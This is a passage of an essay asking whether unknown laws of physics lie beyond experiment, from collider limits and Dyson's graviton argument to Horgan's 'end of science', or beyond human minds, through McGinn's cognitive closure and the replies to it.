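Suppression by energy also has exceptions, and physicists have already benefited from one. The weak force acts through the W boson, whose mass corresponds to about 80 GeV. Radioactive beta decay releases around a thousandth of a GeV, so (*E*/Λ)² is only about 10^-10. Yet physicists were studying beta rays by 1900, more than 80 years before a collider produced a W boson. No stronger force turns a neutron into a proton, so there was no larger effect to hide this tiny one.

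Experimenters also look for other processes that the known forces do not cause. Some theories in which the forces merge near 10^16 GeV predict that protons decay, with an average lifetime of perhaps 10^34 years or more. A tank of 50,000 tons of water contains more than 10^34 protons, so a few years of observation can test lifetimes of that order. Neutrino masses may already reflect physics at very high energies. In one common explanation, a neutrino's mass is about *v*²/Λ, where *v* is 246 GeV, the energy scale of the Higgs field, and Λ is the energy scale of the new physics. Setting Λ to 10^15 GeV gives 0.06 electronvolts, close to the minimum mass that experiments imply for the heaviest neutrino. However, other explanations also fit, and a single number does little to identify which new law is responsible.

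### A collider for the Planck scale

The direct way to find a heavy particle is to supply enough energy to make it. In a circular collider, magnets bend the beam around the ring, and the energy they can handle depends on their strength and on how gently the path curves:

beam energy in GeV ≈ 0.3 × magnetic field in tesla × bending radius in meters

The LHC's magnets reach about 8.3 tesla, and its bending radius is about 2,800 meters. The formula gives 0.3 × 8.3 × 2,800 ≈ 7,000 GeV, or 7 TeV per beam, which matches the design. (The 27-kilometer ring has a radius of about 4,300 meters, but part of it is straight.)

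To reach the Planck energy, 1.2 × 10^19 GeV, a ring with the same magnets would need a radius of about 4.9 × 10^18 meters, or roughly 500 light years. A proton would take more than 3,000 years to complete one lap.

Even this is far too optimistic, because charged particles radiate energy when they travel on a curved path. The energy lost per lap is proportional to the fourth power of the particle's energy and inversely proportional to the ring's radius. An LHC proton loses about a billionth of its energy per lap. A Planck-energy proton in the 500-light-year ring would lose nearly all its energy long before completing a lap. Keeping the loss per lap below the proton's energy would require a ring larger than the observable universe.

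A straight accelerator avoids that problem. At 30 million volts per meter, typical of superconducting designs, it would be about 40,000 light years long, which roughly agrees with Hossenfelder's comparison with the Milky Way. Plasma accelerators have reached fields a thousand times stronger over short distances, but even with those fields the machine would be some 40 light years long. To produce enough collisions, the beams would also have to be vastly more intense than any today, because the chance of a violent collision between two particles falls roughly as the square of the energy.

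The machines physicists are planning would take a much smaller step. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that runs the LHC, wants to build the Future Circular Collider (FCC) in a 90.7-kilometer ring near Geneva. In May 2026 its Council made the first stage of the FCC its preferred next flagship project, and CERN aims to decide on construction by 2028, once its management has worked out how to pay for it (CERN, 2026). WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts the cost at about €16 billion and reports that Germany, the laboratory's largest contributor, has expressed doubts about the financing. The collider could start running in the late 2040s, after the LHC has shut down.

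China's physicists proposed a similar machine, but the government left it out of the five-year plan for 2026–2030 (CERN Courier, 2025). They now hope to join the FCC. According to Physics Today (2026), they will try again for their own machine if the FCC has not been approved by 2029.

The first stage of the FCC would collide electrons with positrons at no more than 365 GeV, well below the LHC's energy, but its strength would be precise measurement. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) reports that it is expected to produce 6 trillion Z bosons, particles that carry the weak force and have a mass of about 91 GeV. If physicists could measure the Z boson's properties to one part in a million, the measurements would be sensitive to new physics at about 90 TeV, since (*E*/Λ)² ≈ 10^-6 at that scale. That is well beyond what the LHC can produce directly, but still about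 a hundred billion times lower than 10^16 GeV.

A proton collider could later use the same tunnel. With 14-tesla magnets and a bending radius of 10 kilometers, the formula gives 42 TeV per beam, six times the LHC's energy. Reaching the Planck scale would take about 19 more sixfold increases. Money and politics could easily stop the sequence much earlier. In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, Canelli (2026) recalls that the US Congress canceled the 83-kilometer Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, after construction had begun. That collider would have had about three times the LHC's energy.

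### Dyson's graviton

A feasible experiment might reveal quantum gravity without reaching the Planck energy, for instance by catching a single graviton. The physicist Freeman Dyson doubted that anyone could. Dyson, in *Is a Graviton Detectable?*, considered an ideal version of LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors. His argument, leaving out numerical factors, has four steps:

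1. A single graviton changes the distance between two mirrors by at most about the Planck length, √(ħ*G*/*c*³), or 1.6 × 10^-35 meters. Here *G* is the strength of gravity, *c* is the speed of light and ħ is the constant that sets the size of quantum effects.
2. Quantum uncertainty blurs the position of a mirror. If the mirror has mass *M* and the distance is *D*, the blur during the time light takes to cross is at least about √(ħ*D*/*Mc*).
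3. The blur must be smaller than the Planck length, which requires *D* to be less than *GM*/*c*².
4. But a mass *M* squeezed into a region that small is a black hole.

LIGO's mirrors are 4 kilometers apart. To satisfy the condition in step 3, each would have to weigh about 2.7 times as much as the Sun. Heavier mirrors reduce the blur, but they would collapse together before the blur was small enough.

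Dyson said he had proved only that detectors of the LIGO type could not detect a single graviton. He then proposed, as a hypothesis, that no conceivable apparatus could. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Incompatible Worldviews Can Coexist*, he concluded that if this hypothesis is true, theories of quantum gravity are untestable and scientifically meaningless, and classical gravity could coexist with quantum matter because no experiment would bring them into conflict.

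Another kind of detector might absorb the graviton, as an atom absorbs light. To a graviton, a particle of matter is a target with an area of roughly the Planck length squared, so a graviton could cross trillions of observable universes filled with water before being absorbed. Packing the matter more tightly again risks creating a black hole. In a detector that avoids this, the chance of absorption is at most about λ/*R*, where *R* is the detector's size and λ is the Compton wavelength of its particles, a quantum length that is tiny for anything at least as heavy as an electron. *Gravitational Absorption Lines* (2019) extends this conclusion to all types of bound states and treats whole galaxies as possible detectors.

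The limit applies to detecting one particular graviton. In *Nonquantum Gravity* (2008), Boughn says this is impossible in principle with any reasonable probability, but thinks Dyson's wider conjecture remains ambiguous. Earlier, in *Can Gravitons Be Detected?*, Rothman and Boughn devised an idealized thought experiment that could detect a graviton, but it failed once they included realistic physics. *Spin gravitational resonance and graviton detection* (2016) also found no fundamental law against detection, but concluded that its own method, based on the spin of particles in a magnetic field, would not work in practice.

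The most optimistic reply relies on the number of gravitons in a strong gravitational wave. If gravitons exist, the first wave that LIGO detected, in 2015, contained on the order of 10^20 of them per cubic meter as it passed through the Earth. With so many passing through, a detector may absorb one even though its chance of absorbing any given one is minute. Carney, Domcke and Rodd (2023), in *Graviton detection and the quantization of gravity*, argue that several existing and planned detectors could be sensitive to single gravitons in this sense.

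But a click in such a detector would not prove that gravity is quantized. Matter can absorb energy in fixed amounts even from a smooth classical wave, so classical and quantum theories of gravity both predict clicks. To prove it, physicists would need to find a pattern that no classical wave can produce, which is much harder. *Signatures of an Entangled Graviton Duet* (2026) finds that recent schemes for detecting single gravitons have not fully dealt with the restrictions of the real universe, and turns to detecting gravitons in pairs to look for such a pattern. Nobody can make detectable gravitational waves in a laboratory, so experimenters have to rely on waves from astronomical sources.

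### Evidence without gravitons

Dyson's conclusion about meaningless theories does not follow from his hypothesis, because a theory can have testable consequences even if its particles cannot be detected individually. Hossenfelder's blog Backreaction (2013) points out that Brownian motion, the visible jitter of small grains in a liquid, gave people evidence of atoms long before they could see one.

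In 2017 two groups of physicists proposed a tabletop test of whether gravity is classical. An experimenter puts each of two tiny masses into a quantum superposition of two positions and lets them interact only through gravity. If the masses become entangled, gravity cannot be an ordinary classical field, under assumptions that most physicists find mild. The size of the effect depends on *Gm*²*t*/ħ*d*. For masses *m* of 10^-14 kilograms held *d* = 0.2 millimeters apart for *t* = 2 seconds, that comes to about 0.6, which is large enough to measure. The test doesn't require Planck-scale energy. The hard part is creating the superpositions, since these masses are hundreds of millions of times heavier than anything experimenters had put into one by then.

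The early universe offers another route, since it may have reached energies near 10^16 GeV. According to Nautilus, Dyson once told the physicist Lawrence Krauss that nobody would ever measure a graviton. Krauss and Wilczek have argued that cosmology could still show that gravity is quantized. In the theory of inflation, a very rapid early expansion stretched quantum fluctuations of gravity into waves that would have left a pattern in the cosmic microwave background. The strength of those waves is proportional to ħ, so they would not exist without quantum gravity.

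This evidence would depend on inflation having happened, and nobody can rerun inflation to check. In *Nineteenth and Twentieth Century Clouds Over the Twenty-First Century Virtual Observatory*, a review of the prospects for astronomy, the cosmologist James Peebles warned that inflation can fit so many starting conditions that measurements of the early universe might be no more than a "just so" story.

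Both routes could show that gravity is quantum, but they would do little to show which theory of quantum gravity is right, because the main candidates agree at low energies and differ near the Planck scale. Even if a machine proposed the correct theory, testing it would be just as hard. Part of quantum gravity may therefore be accessible to experiment even if the full law is not.

### Horgan's case and his bet

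The science writer John Horgan made the best-known case for hidden laws in his 1996 book *The End of Science*. In *The End of Physics?*, Horgan (2025) recalls that as a reporter he had hoped to cover the discovery of a unified theory. By 1991, when he interviewed the string theorist Edward Witten, he had realized that string theory and its rivals describe events at about 10^-35 meters, too small for any conceivable experiment to probe. Witten answered that "good wrong ideas are extremely scarce". Horgan concluded that the search for a unified theory would fail and that physicists would increasingly produce untestable speculation, which he called ironic science.

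In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory by 2020. He won, but the bet was a poor test of his thesis. It ran for 18 years, and most physics prizes since 1985 have gone to discoveries more than 20 years old, so he would probably have won even if a theorist had found the right theory on the day they made the bet.

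A better test of Horgan's pessimism came from a reply that the physicists David Gross and Witten published in the Wall Street Journal in 1996. According to the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, they presented string theory and supersymmetry as promising ideas that two colliders of the time, the Tevatron and LEP, were about to test. Neither collider found a supersymmetric particle, and the LHC has not found one either. These results support Horgan's pessimism, although they concern energies that colliders can reach, and his argument was about the Planck scale.

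The weak point in his argument is the assumption that anything too small to probe directly is untestable. Physicists have tried to test such small scales indirectly, through proton decay, neutrino masses and the tabletop test. These efforts have not yet produced a test that could decide between unified theories, so his prediction still stands, though it has not been proved.

Horgan has become more hopeful. In 2020 he set out to learn the mathematics of quantum mechanics, and he wrote in *My Doubts about The End of Science* (2023) that this made him question his thesis. By November 2025 he thought that quantum computers might restore the feedback between theory and experiment that drove physics in the early 20th century, though he still expected that physics would never explain why we exist. Thirty years after the book, he told an interviewer for Flux that he would not retract anything.

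His hope is more compatible with his thesis than it seems, because a quantum computer would mainly help physicists work out what the known laws imply. It could make physics exciting again without revealing the hidden laws.

### The announcements of around 1900

The usual reply to Horgan is that physicists thought their subject was finished around 1900, just before relativity and quantum theory. The most famous example is Lord Kelvin, who supposedly said that there was nothing new to discover in physics and that only two small clouds remained.

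Kelvin did not say this. *Kelvin's clouds* (Passon, 2021) compares the lecture he gave in 1900 with 13 accounts of it in textbooks and popular books, and finds all 13 inaccurate. Kelvin did describe two clouds. The first was the question of how the Earth could move through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. The second was a theorem, at odds with measurements, about how heat energy divides among the motions of molecules. But he never called the clouds small. He said the first was "very dense" and spent 45 paragraphs on the second.

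Albert Michelson, who had measured the speed of light with great precision, came closer to announcing the end. In 1903 he wrote that physicists had discovered all of the more important fundamental laws and facts, and that future discoveries would have to be looked for in the sixth decimal place. But he was arguing that precise measurement could lead to new discoveries. His examples, reprinted by Today in Science History, included irregularities in the motion of Uranus and the discovery of argon, which Lord Rayleigh had found after noticing that nitrogen from the air was about half a percent denser than nitrogen from chemical compounds. A reader of Nintil points out that Michelson had also warned, in an 1894 speech, that it is never safe to say that physics has no marvels in store.

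Peebles cites the historian Lawrence Badash, who surveyed academic opinion of the period and called the belief that science was nearly complete a "low-grade infection". Peebles doubts that this belief affected the research of leading physicists. He finds a clearer case in the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who thought his field was fast approaching the limits of knowledge because one comet was so much like another.

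So the record contains fewer false announcements that physics is finished than people suppose, and even a longer record would not prove much. Every such announcement will be false until physics is finished, so we would see a perfect record of failure even if the end were very near. The episode does show that the confidence of eminent scientists is weak evidence that the laws are complete.

The clouds Kelvin described in 1900 concerned light and ordinary gases, which anyone with a good laboratory could study. Today's clearest sign of missing laws is dark matter, which has so far been detected only through its gravity. Michelson was also partly right, since physicists still use the electromagnetism and thermodynamics of his time. Peebles describes these theories as part of a hierarchy of approximations that may, for all we will ever know, run arbitrarily deep.

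### From what is to what could be

Robbert Dijkgraaf, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study, gave a different answer in the Quanta Magazine essay that described the desert scenario. He argued that people who measure progress by new particles and forces overlook most of physics. Fundamental laws can also emerge from the collective behavior of many parts. Sound in a solid, for example, comes in packets called phonons, which behave much like particles of light, although no phonon exists apart from the vibrating atoms.

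Dijkgraaf imagined physicists reversing their usual method by first writing down a new law and then designing a material that obeys it. Theorists have already cataloged many exotic phases of matter that nature may never have produced, and experimenters have begun to make some of them. He described this as a shift "from studying what is to what could be", and thought such exploration had barely begun.

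Philip Anderson, a physicist who studied solids, had made the main argument for this view in a 1972 essay, *More Is Different*. He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that someone who knows them can therefore reconstruct the world, because large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody would guess from a few. One of his examples was ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that flips inside out about 30 billion times a second. A sugar molecule, which obeys the same symmetrical laws, keeps its left- or right-handed form practically forever. Anderson concluded that each level of complexity needs its own concepts, and that finding them is as fundamental as particle physics. He also coined the word "Horganism" for unwarranted pessimism about science.

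Woit (2020), a longtime critic of string theory, replied to Dijkgraaf on his blog the same day. He read Dijkgraaf as conceding to Horgan that elementary particle physics was over and that physicists would now study materials instead. He contrasted this with Gross and Witten, who insisted in 1996 that new revolutions in fundamental physics were coming.

The mathematical physicist John Baez objected in the comments that Dijkgraaf clearly did not think fundamental physics was complete, since he had named dark matter and dark energy as unsolved problems. Woit agreed that open problems remained, but he understood Horgan to be claiming that progress on them would stop. Woit knew of no promising idea for calculating the amount of dark energy.

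Much of this dispute disappears once the three claims are separated. Dijkgraaf gives good reasons to think that known laws still have consequences left to discover. Woit is talking about hidden laws, which new materials do not reveal, however many we make. In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin said that the study of what one can build with known laws already has a name, engineering, though he did not mean this as an insult. Replying to a harsher version of the complaint, the computer scientist Peter Shor said that researchers often build special materials to understand nature, just as chemists make new compounds to learn about chemistry.

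The two fields may also be less separate than Woit suggests. Another reader noted that physicists could have discovered quantum mechanics entirely through experiments on materials. A particle's quantum wavelength is Planck's constant divided by its momentum, so quantum effects appear over larger distances when particles move slowly, as they do at low temperatures. If nature has another basic constant of that kind, physicists might discover it in experiments on cold materials before they find it with a collider. The reader admitted that such a discovery could take centuries.

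## The argument that human minds are closed to some truths

A limit on human understanding would stop only humans, whereas an obstacle such as the size of a Planck-scale collider would stop any discoverer. The best-known argument for such a limit is that the human brain is an evolved organ, like a stomach or a wing, so there should be truths it cannot handle. The philosopher Owen Flanagan named this kind of view "new mysterianism". Its proponents have written mostly about consciousness, particularly how a brain can produce experience, so it is not obvious how much of their argument applies to physics.

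### What cognitive closure means

McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989) gave the idea its exact form by defining cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property of the world, or to a theory, exactly when none of the ways it can form concepts could ever let it grasp that property or understand that theory.

The definition applies to kinds of mind, not to individuals who lack time or schooling. A property can be open to one kind of mind and closed to another. For example, the property of being an electron is presumably open to people and closed to monkeys, but it is still real.

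People cannot see radio waves but understand them well, so being unable to perceive something is not enough for closure. McGinn contrasts this with a "Humean" mind, named after the philosopher David Hume, in which every idea is a copy of something the mind has perceived. A creature with such a mind could heat a sealed container of gas, find that the pressure rises, and wonder why. But it could never form the idea of molecules too small to see, so the explanation would be closed to it.

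Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, give three further requirements for the claim. The obstacle must lie in the thinker, which rules out limits such as the cosmic horizon. People must be unable in principle to reach the truth, not just held back by a lack of money or interest, and this inability must be complete.

McGinn thinks that closure depends on a problem's type, not its size. He suspects that the true theory of consciousness is fairly simple, and that our descendants could grow much larger frontal lobes and still miss it if they kept forming concepts as we do. Closure in his sense therefore hides particular kinds of truth rather than everything above some level of difficulty. Physicists could have run into a closed law in 1850, when discoveries took less effort. Evidence that discoveries now take more effort therefore doesn't suggest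 that people are getting close to truths they cannot grasp.

He also distinguishes relative closure, where some possible minds could solve a problem that others could not, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could solve it. Non-human minds might discover a law that is closed to humans only in the relative sense, but an absolutely closed law would not be part of accessible physics.

### Four versions of the argument

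Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds can solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. *Part 5* of a five-part interview (Landau and Chomsky, 2020) traces the distinction to an essay Chomsky published in 1976. In *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, Chomsky explains it using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's idea that the mind supplies a limited range of "admissible hypotheses" and scientists can choose only among those. Chomsky has called the source of these hypotheses the science-forming faculty, meaning whatever parts of the mind are used in scientific inquiry.

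Chomsky draws an analogy with language. He argues that children learn to speak from surprisingly little evidence because their biology prepares them for languages of a certain kind. The same preparation would prevent them from picking up a very different kind of language in the usual way. A science-forming faculty would likewise put some theories within easy reach and others out of reach. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) compares this to how the genes that give us arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings. He considers it a truism that such limits exist, and thinks we should be grateful for them, since a mind without any built-in structure could achieve nothing.

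The philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of the argument covers every possible mind. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that anything capable of belief must have some internal structure, and that any structure will rule out some beliefs, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Fodor also held that people build all their ideas from a stock of innate basic concepts, which may not include the ones that true science needs. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, finds this claim about innate concepts hard to believe, because it implies that Aristotle was born with the concepts needed to form the idea of a proton. But the argument from structure does not depend on innate concepts. If it is sound, it applies to machines too, though the thoughts closed to a machine may differ from those closed to us.

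The psychologist Steven Pinker gave evolutionary reasons for thinking that human minds are closed to some truths in *How the Mind Works* (1997). Natural selection tends to produce solutions that use few resources and work well enough for the problems animals face. Our ancestors could survive and raise children without understanding the universe, so we should not expect selection to have equipped us to understand all of it.

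McGinn's 1993 version is the only one that identifies a specific limit. He conjectured that people understand things only by breaking them down into simple elements that combine according to laws, as words combine into sentences by the rules of grammar. He called this "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings", or CALM. He argued that consciousness, the self and free will do not break down in this way, so their true explanations are beyond us.

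Physics offers a test of this conjecture. Describing 300 electron spins one at a time takes 600 numbers, but describing them together can take 2^300. The state of the whole is then not a combination of states that the parts have separately, yet physicists have a precise theory of it. McGinn could reply that the 2^300 numbers are themselves elements that change according to a law. But if CALM covers this case, it is hard to say what it excludes.

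### From finite brains to closed physics

Applied to physics, the shared argument runs as follows:

1. Human brains are finite products of evolution.
2. Every such system has things that it cannot represent.
3. Some truths of physics are among the things that human brains cannot represent.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and the second is true in at least one sense. A brain with at most 2^*n* distinguishable states can have at most 2^*n* different thoughts, but arithmetic alone has infinitely many truths. So almost all of them are beyond any given brain or any machine of fixed size.

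The third premise does not follow from the first two. All the truths that a brain cannot hold might be long and dull, such as the sum of two numbers with 10^100 digits each. The basic laws that physicists know are short enough that the main equations of general relativity and the Standard Model fit on a page or two. A finite mind could know every basic law of nature and still miss nearly every other truth. To show that some law is closed to us, we would need to know something about the particular limits of human brains and about the kind of law that remains undiscovered, and the first two premises don't include either.

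Vlerick identifies another gap, between a way of representing something and the thing itself. Imagine one creature that locates a point by its coordinates, and another that divides space into squares, then divides the square containing the point into smaller squares, and so on. Each may be unable to think in the other's way, but both can locate any point as precisely as they like. Similarly, in 1925 and 1926 Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger produced versions of quantum mechanics that looked completely different but turned out to be equivalent. A mind could therefore be unable to form many theories and still have an adequate one for every part of physics. Vlerick claims only that built-in constraints do not settle whether the human mind is like this.

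Pinker's point about evolution does not show that some truths are closed to us either. Our ancestors had no use for knowledge of electrons or quantum gravity, so by the same reasoning we should understand neither, yet we learned about electrons. Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, adds that brains did not evolve to discover their own origins, but people discovered them anyway.

Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from evolution. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) quotes Rescher's view that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible. This argument is no stronger than Pinker's about fundamental physics. To survive, an animal only needs the world to be fairly predictable at the scale of food and predators, and it would be whatever the laws were at 10^-35 meters.

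### Rats, cats and people

Mysterians often argue from the limits of other animals. In a prime-number maze, a rat must turn at each prime-numbered junction, such as the second, third, fifth and seventh. Chomsky says that no amount of training can teach rats to do this, because they lack the concept of a prime number. A cat can watch a game of chess and bat a pawn off the board without knowing that the game has rules. If rats and cats are closed to things that people find easy, people may be closed to things that some other mind would find easy.

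In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn proposes a "law of biological closure", by which every organism is built to know some things and not others. But the clear cases are all species without science or human language, so they are weak evidence about humans, who have both.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected, in a debate that Boudry moderated, that other animals cannot even understand the questions. A dog will never wonder whether there is a largest prime, let alone find out. People can ask such questions, discuss them and improve them. Mysterians therefore need an example of a question that a mind can understand but never answer, and other animals do not provide one. Boudry doubts that any such questions exist.

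In 1989, McGinn described an imaginary "Humean mind" that can ask why heated gas presses harder on its container but cannot form the concept of a molecule. The example shows that a mind could coherently ask a question whose answer it cannot grasp, but an imaginary mind is not evidence that people are in that position. His real example is children, who can often see a problem without being able to work out the answer. But children grow up, so they better illustrate a temporary limit.

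Dennett's objection has less force against truths that answer questions nobody can ask. Chomsky expects the mind's structure to limit the questions we can formulate as well as the answers. The animal analogy supports this part of the argument best, but this part is also the hardest to test. Boudry replies that nothing can be said about such questions, and that it is arrogant to presume that some will stay unknown forever, though it is not arrogant to say that some might. But people may later be able to ask a question that they cannot ask today. Nobody in 1800 could have asked what holds an atomic nucleus together, because the concept of a nucleus did not exist until Ernest Rutherford supplied it in 1911.

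Language probably does make the gap between a cat and a person a difference in kind, as Chomsky himself thinks. A vervet monkey's call is tied directly to a trigger, such as fluttering leaves that may signal a predator, while people can combine words without limit and use them without any such trigger. Language also lets people refer to things they do not understand, and so set themselves problems in a way a cat cannot. McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, argues that someone could be completely wrong about consciousness and still have beliefs about it. Similarly, physicists use "dark matter" to refer to whatever supplies the extra gravity in galaxies. They can then map it, weigh it and rule out candidates without knowing what it is.

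Creatures with language can form infinitely many thoughts, but that doesn't mean they can form every thought, so some truths may still be closed to them. Chomsky points out that there are infinitely many whole numbers, yet they do not include all the real numbers. A person facing an unknown theory is still in a better position than a cat facing chess, because the person can at least look for the theory, but they may or may not be able to find it.

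### Having a theory and grasping it

Much of the dispute depends on what "understand" means. Boudry and colleagues distinguish representational access, the ability to produce an accurate scientific theory of some part of the world, from imaginative understanding, an intuitive grasp of that theory. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube.

We can work out the properties of a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, without picturing it. Each corner of a square has two coordinates, which we can set to 0 or 1, so a square has 2² = 4 corners. A cube has 2³ = 8, and a tesseract has 2⁴ = 16. An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one coordinate. Each of the 16 corners therefore has four edges, and since every edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. To get a square face, we choose two of the four coordinates to vary, which we can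 do in six ways, and fix the other two, which we can do in four ways, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 faces. The distance between opposite corners is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, exactly twice the length of an edge. These results are as certain as any about the cube, but few if any mathematicians can picture a tesseract as they can picture a cube.

The two abilities can therefore come apart, which gives four possible situations for any part of nature:

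| | People could grasp the true theory | People could not grasp it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can produce it** | Ordinary scientific success | An accurate theory that nobody finds intuitive |
| **People cannot produce it** | Another mind could find it and teach it to them | Closure in both senses |

Vlerick and Boudry discuss three of these cases. Instead of the lower-left case, they consider people who cannot reach the true theory but grasp a false one, as astronomers once grasped the theory that the Sun circles the Earth. The lower-left case matters if machines make discoveries, because people would then be limited in finding theories but not in understanding them.

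Boudry and colleagues accuse McGinn and Chomsky of shifting between the two kinds of limit. McGinn's definition already conflates them, since it treats grasping a property and understanding a theory as much the same thing. In later work he concluded that the correct theory of consciousness is inaccessible to the human intellect, which is a representational claim. Yet much of his support for it was psychological. He wrote that the connection between mind and brain is "numbingly difficult to make sense of" and that the head spins. People have felt much the same about quantum mechanics, but they still discovered it. Chomsky first described mysteries as questions whose answers the science-forming faculty can never reach, and later as phenomena "beyond human understanding", which could mean either kind of limit.

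The accusation is not entirely fair to McGinn. In 1989 he considered whether people might have the answer and still feel mystified, because they know brains through the senses and experience through introspection. He rejected this idea because he thought the mystery would disappear if God gave us the answer. His main argument at the time was also about forming concepts, not about feeling baffled. He argued that people form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe, as they arrived at the concept of molecules by imagining very small objects. But someone who studies a brain, he thought, observes only things arranged in space, and no extension of those would explain experience. If people can form concepts only in this way, that is an argument for a representational limit.

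Chomsky draws a similar distinction when he discusses gravity. In the 17th century, scientists counted a phenomenon as understood only if they could explain it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Isaac Newton's law of gravity gave accurate predictions, but Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another through empty space. According to Chomsky, physicists never solved this mystery and instead lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories about it. Physicists can have an excellent theory of something that remains a mystery in this sense, so such mysteries don't stop them from making discoveries.

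Gravity is also a less permanent mystery than Chomsky suggests. Newton found it absurd that one body could act directly on another far away, and more than two centuries later Einstein's general relativity removed that feature. In his theory, a change in one place spreads through the surrounding space at the speed of light. The theory relies on curved space-time, which is hard to picture, but physicists who work with it for years develop some intuition for it.

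### Could anyone know that a mystery is permanent?

Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth about 40,000 years ago. They would have found hunter-gatherers with no writing or mathematics, whose brains had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. A mysterian among the visitors might have reported that evolution had built flat geometry into these creatures, and that curved space-time would always be beyond their understanding. Human biology has barely changed since then, yet people developed general relativity with the help of writing, mathematics and one another.

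McGinn mentions the same people for the opposite purpose. He asks us to consider the claim that Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe around that time, could know everything, to show how dogmatic it is to assume this of our species. The comparison works against him if their brains were as good as ours. Chomsky sees no sign that human cognitive capacity has evolved since our ancestors left Africa, perhaps 50,000 to 80,000 years ago. If he is right, people were capable of understanding relativity for tens of thousands of years before they had any use for it.

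The thought experiment refutes the direct inference from the conditions in which brains evolved to the conclusion that some truths are closed to us. Like Hilbert's story about Comte and the stars, it is much weaker evidence that no truths are closed to us, because if the visitors had been right about some other theory, we would not know that the theory existed.

Dennett had a more general reply to claims of permanent mystery. He wrote that stating a question people will supposedly never answer starts to undermine the claim, because "you raise a topic of investigation". Chomsky also thinks people should push against their limits. But starting an investigation does not ensure that it will succeed. The Humean mind could measure its gas for centuries and discover that the pressure rises by the same amount with each degree, without getting any closer to the idea of a molecule.

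The most ambitious reply is that mysterians contradict themselves. Boudry and colleagues argue that McGinn can know that people will never explain consciousness only if he knows what consciousness is like, how the human mind works and why the two do not match. But his own theory implies that he cannot know that much about consciousness.

The charge of contradiction has a good answer. A photographer who knows how black-and-white film works knows that it won't record the color of a dress, even if she has never seen the dress. McGinn could similarly know that human concepts leave something out without knowing what it is. His 2021 distinction between referring to a thing and knowing truths about it supports the same answer. But he hasn't justified his confidence, because nobody understands the human mind as well as photographers understand film. McGinn himself called CALM only a "stab" at a theory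 of how people think.

Mysterians can also avoid the charge of contradiction by claiming less. Boudry and colleagues credit the philosopher Uriah Kriegel with a more consistent and more radical mysterianism, which they describe as second-order ignorance: we know neither the answer nor why it seems so mysterious to us. However, according to *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, a reply that defends McGinn, Kriegel argues directly against mysterianism and also objects to one of the arguments that closure is possible. Second-order ignorance avoids the contradiction because it requires no theory of the mind. But someone who does not know why a problem is baffling has no grounds for saying it always will be.

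Boudry and colleagues argue that the mysterians bear the burden of proof and must show that no possible combination of aids to thought would ever help. Nobody could show that, since nobody knows what aids people will invent. But optimists cannot show that some combination will be enough for every problem either. Without a much better theory of human thought, the reasonable position is that closure is possible but no one has identified a case of it.

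### What carries over to physics

McGinn's specific arguments don't apply well to physics. They depend on people knowing consciousness from the inside and brains from the outside. He also argues that we cannot form the concept of a bat's experience of echolocation because we have never had it, and that a full theory of consciousness would require such concepts. No law of physics seems to require a physicist to have had a particular experience. McGinn even suggests that our talent for the science of matter in motion may make us bad at the science of mind. He allows that some of cosmology and quantum theory may be close to the limit of what we can understand, but he places them within it.

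His account of how people form concepts is also at its weakest in physics. He admits that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection, and he imagines a godlike mind that could form all its concepts the way we form mathematical ones. Physicists already form many of their concepts this way. Mathematicians worked out the geometry of curved spaces with any number of dimensions decades before Einstein needed it, and they did not do so by looking at small objects and imagining smaller ones.

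The general arguments of Fodor and Chomsky apply to physics, as they do to every subject, but they show only that closure is possible. If a law of physics were closed to people, they might, like the Humean mind with its gas, have formulas that fit the measurements but no theory that explains the formulas.

Quantum gravity does not look like a case of this. Theorists have invented several candidate theories, and they most need an experiment to choose between them. A better candidate for closure is the amount of dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. Astronomers discovered the acceleration in 1998 and have since measured how much dark energy there is. Physicists therefore have a clear question and a number to check the answer against, but no convincing idea for calculating that number. But 28 years is not a long time to be stuck. Astronomers knew by 1859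 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's law, and Einstein explained why 56 years later.

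## Whether tools, teamwork and general reasoning remove the limit

The case for cognitive closure is strongest for a single brain with no equipment, but physicists don't work that way. Boudry and colleagues compare thinking with perception, which instruments have extended to ultraviolet light and gravitational waves. Writing, mathematics, computers and other people extend thought in a similar way, so on this view we can infer little about what people can discover from the limits of an unaided brain.

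### How aids to thought combine

Each aid makes up for a different weakness. Writing preserves intermediate results that a person would otherwise forget. Mathematics lets people draw correct conclusions about things they cannot picture, and computers do most of the calculation, as when climate scientists simulate the atmosphere. People can also divide a problem among themselves. The experimenters who discovered the Higgs boson understand every detail of the discovery between them, though probably no single physicist does.

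Analogies extend intuition, and one analogy can build on another. Rutherford pictured electrons circling the nucleus as planets circle the Sun. Planetary orbits had once been hard to grasp too, and Newton explained them by imagining a cannonball shot from a mountaintop.

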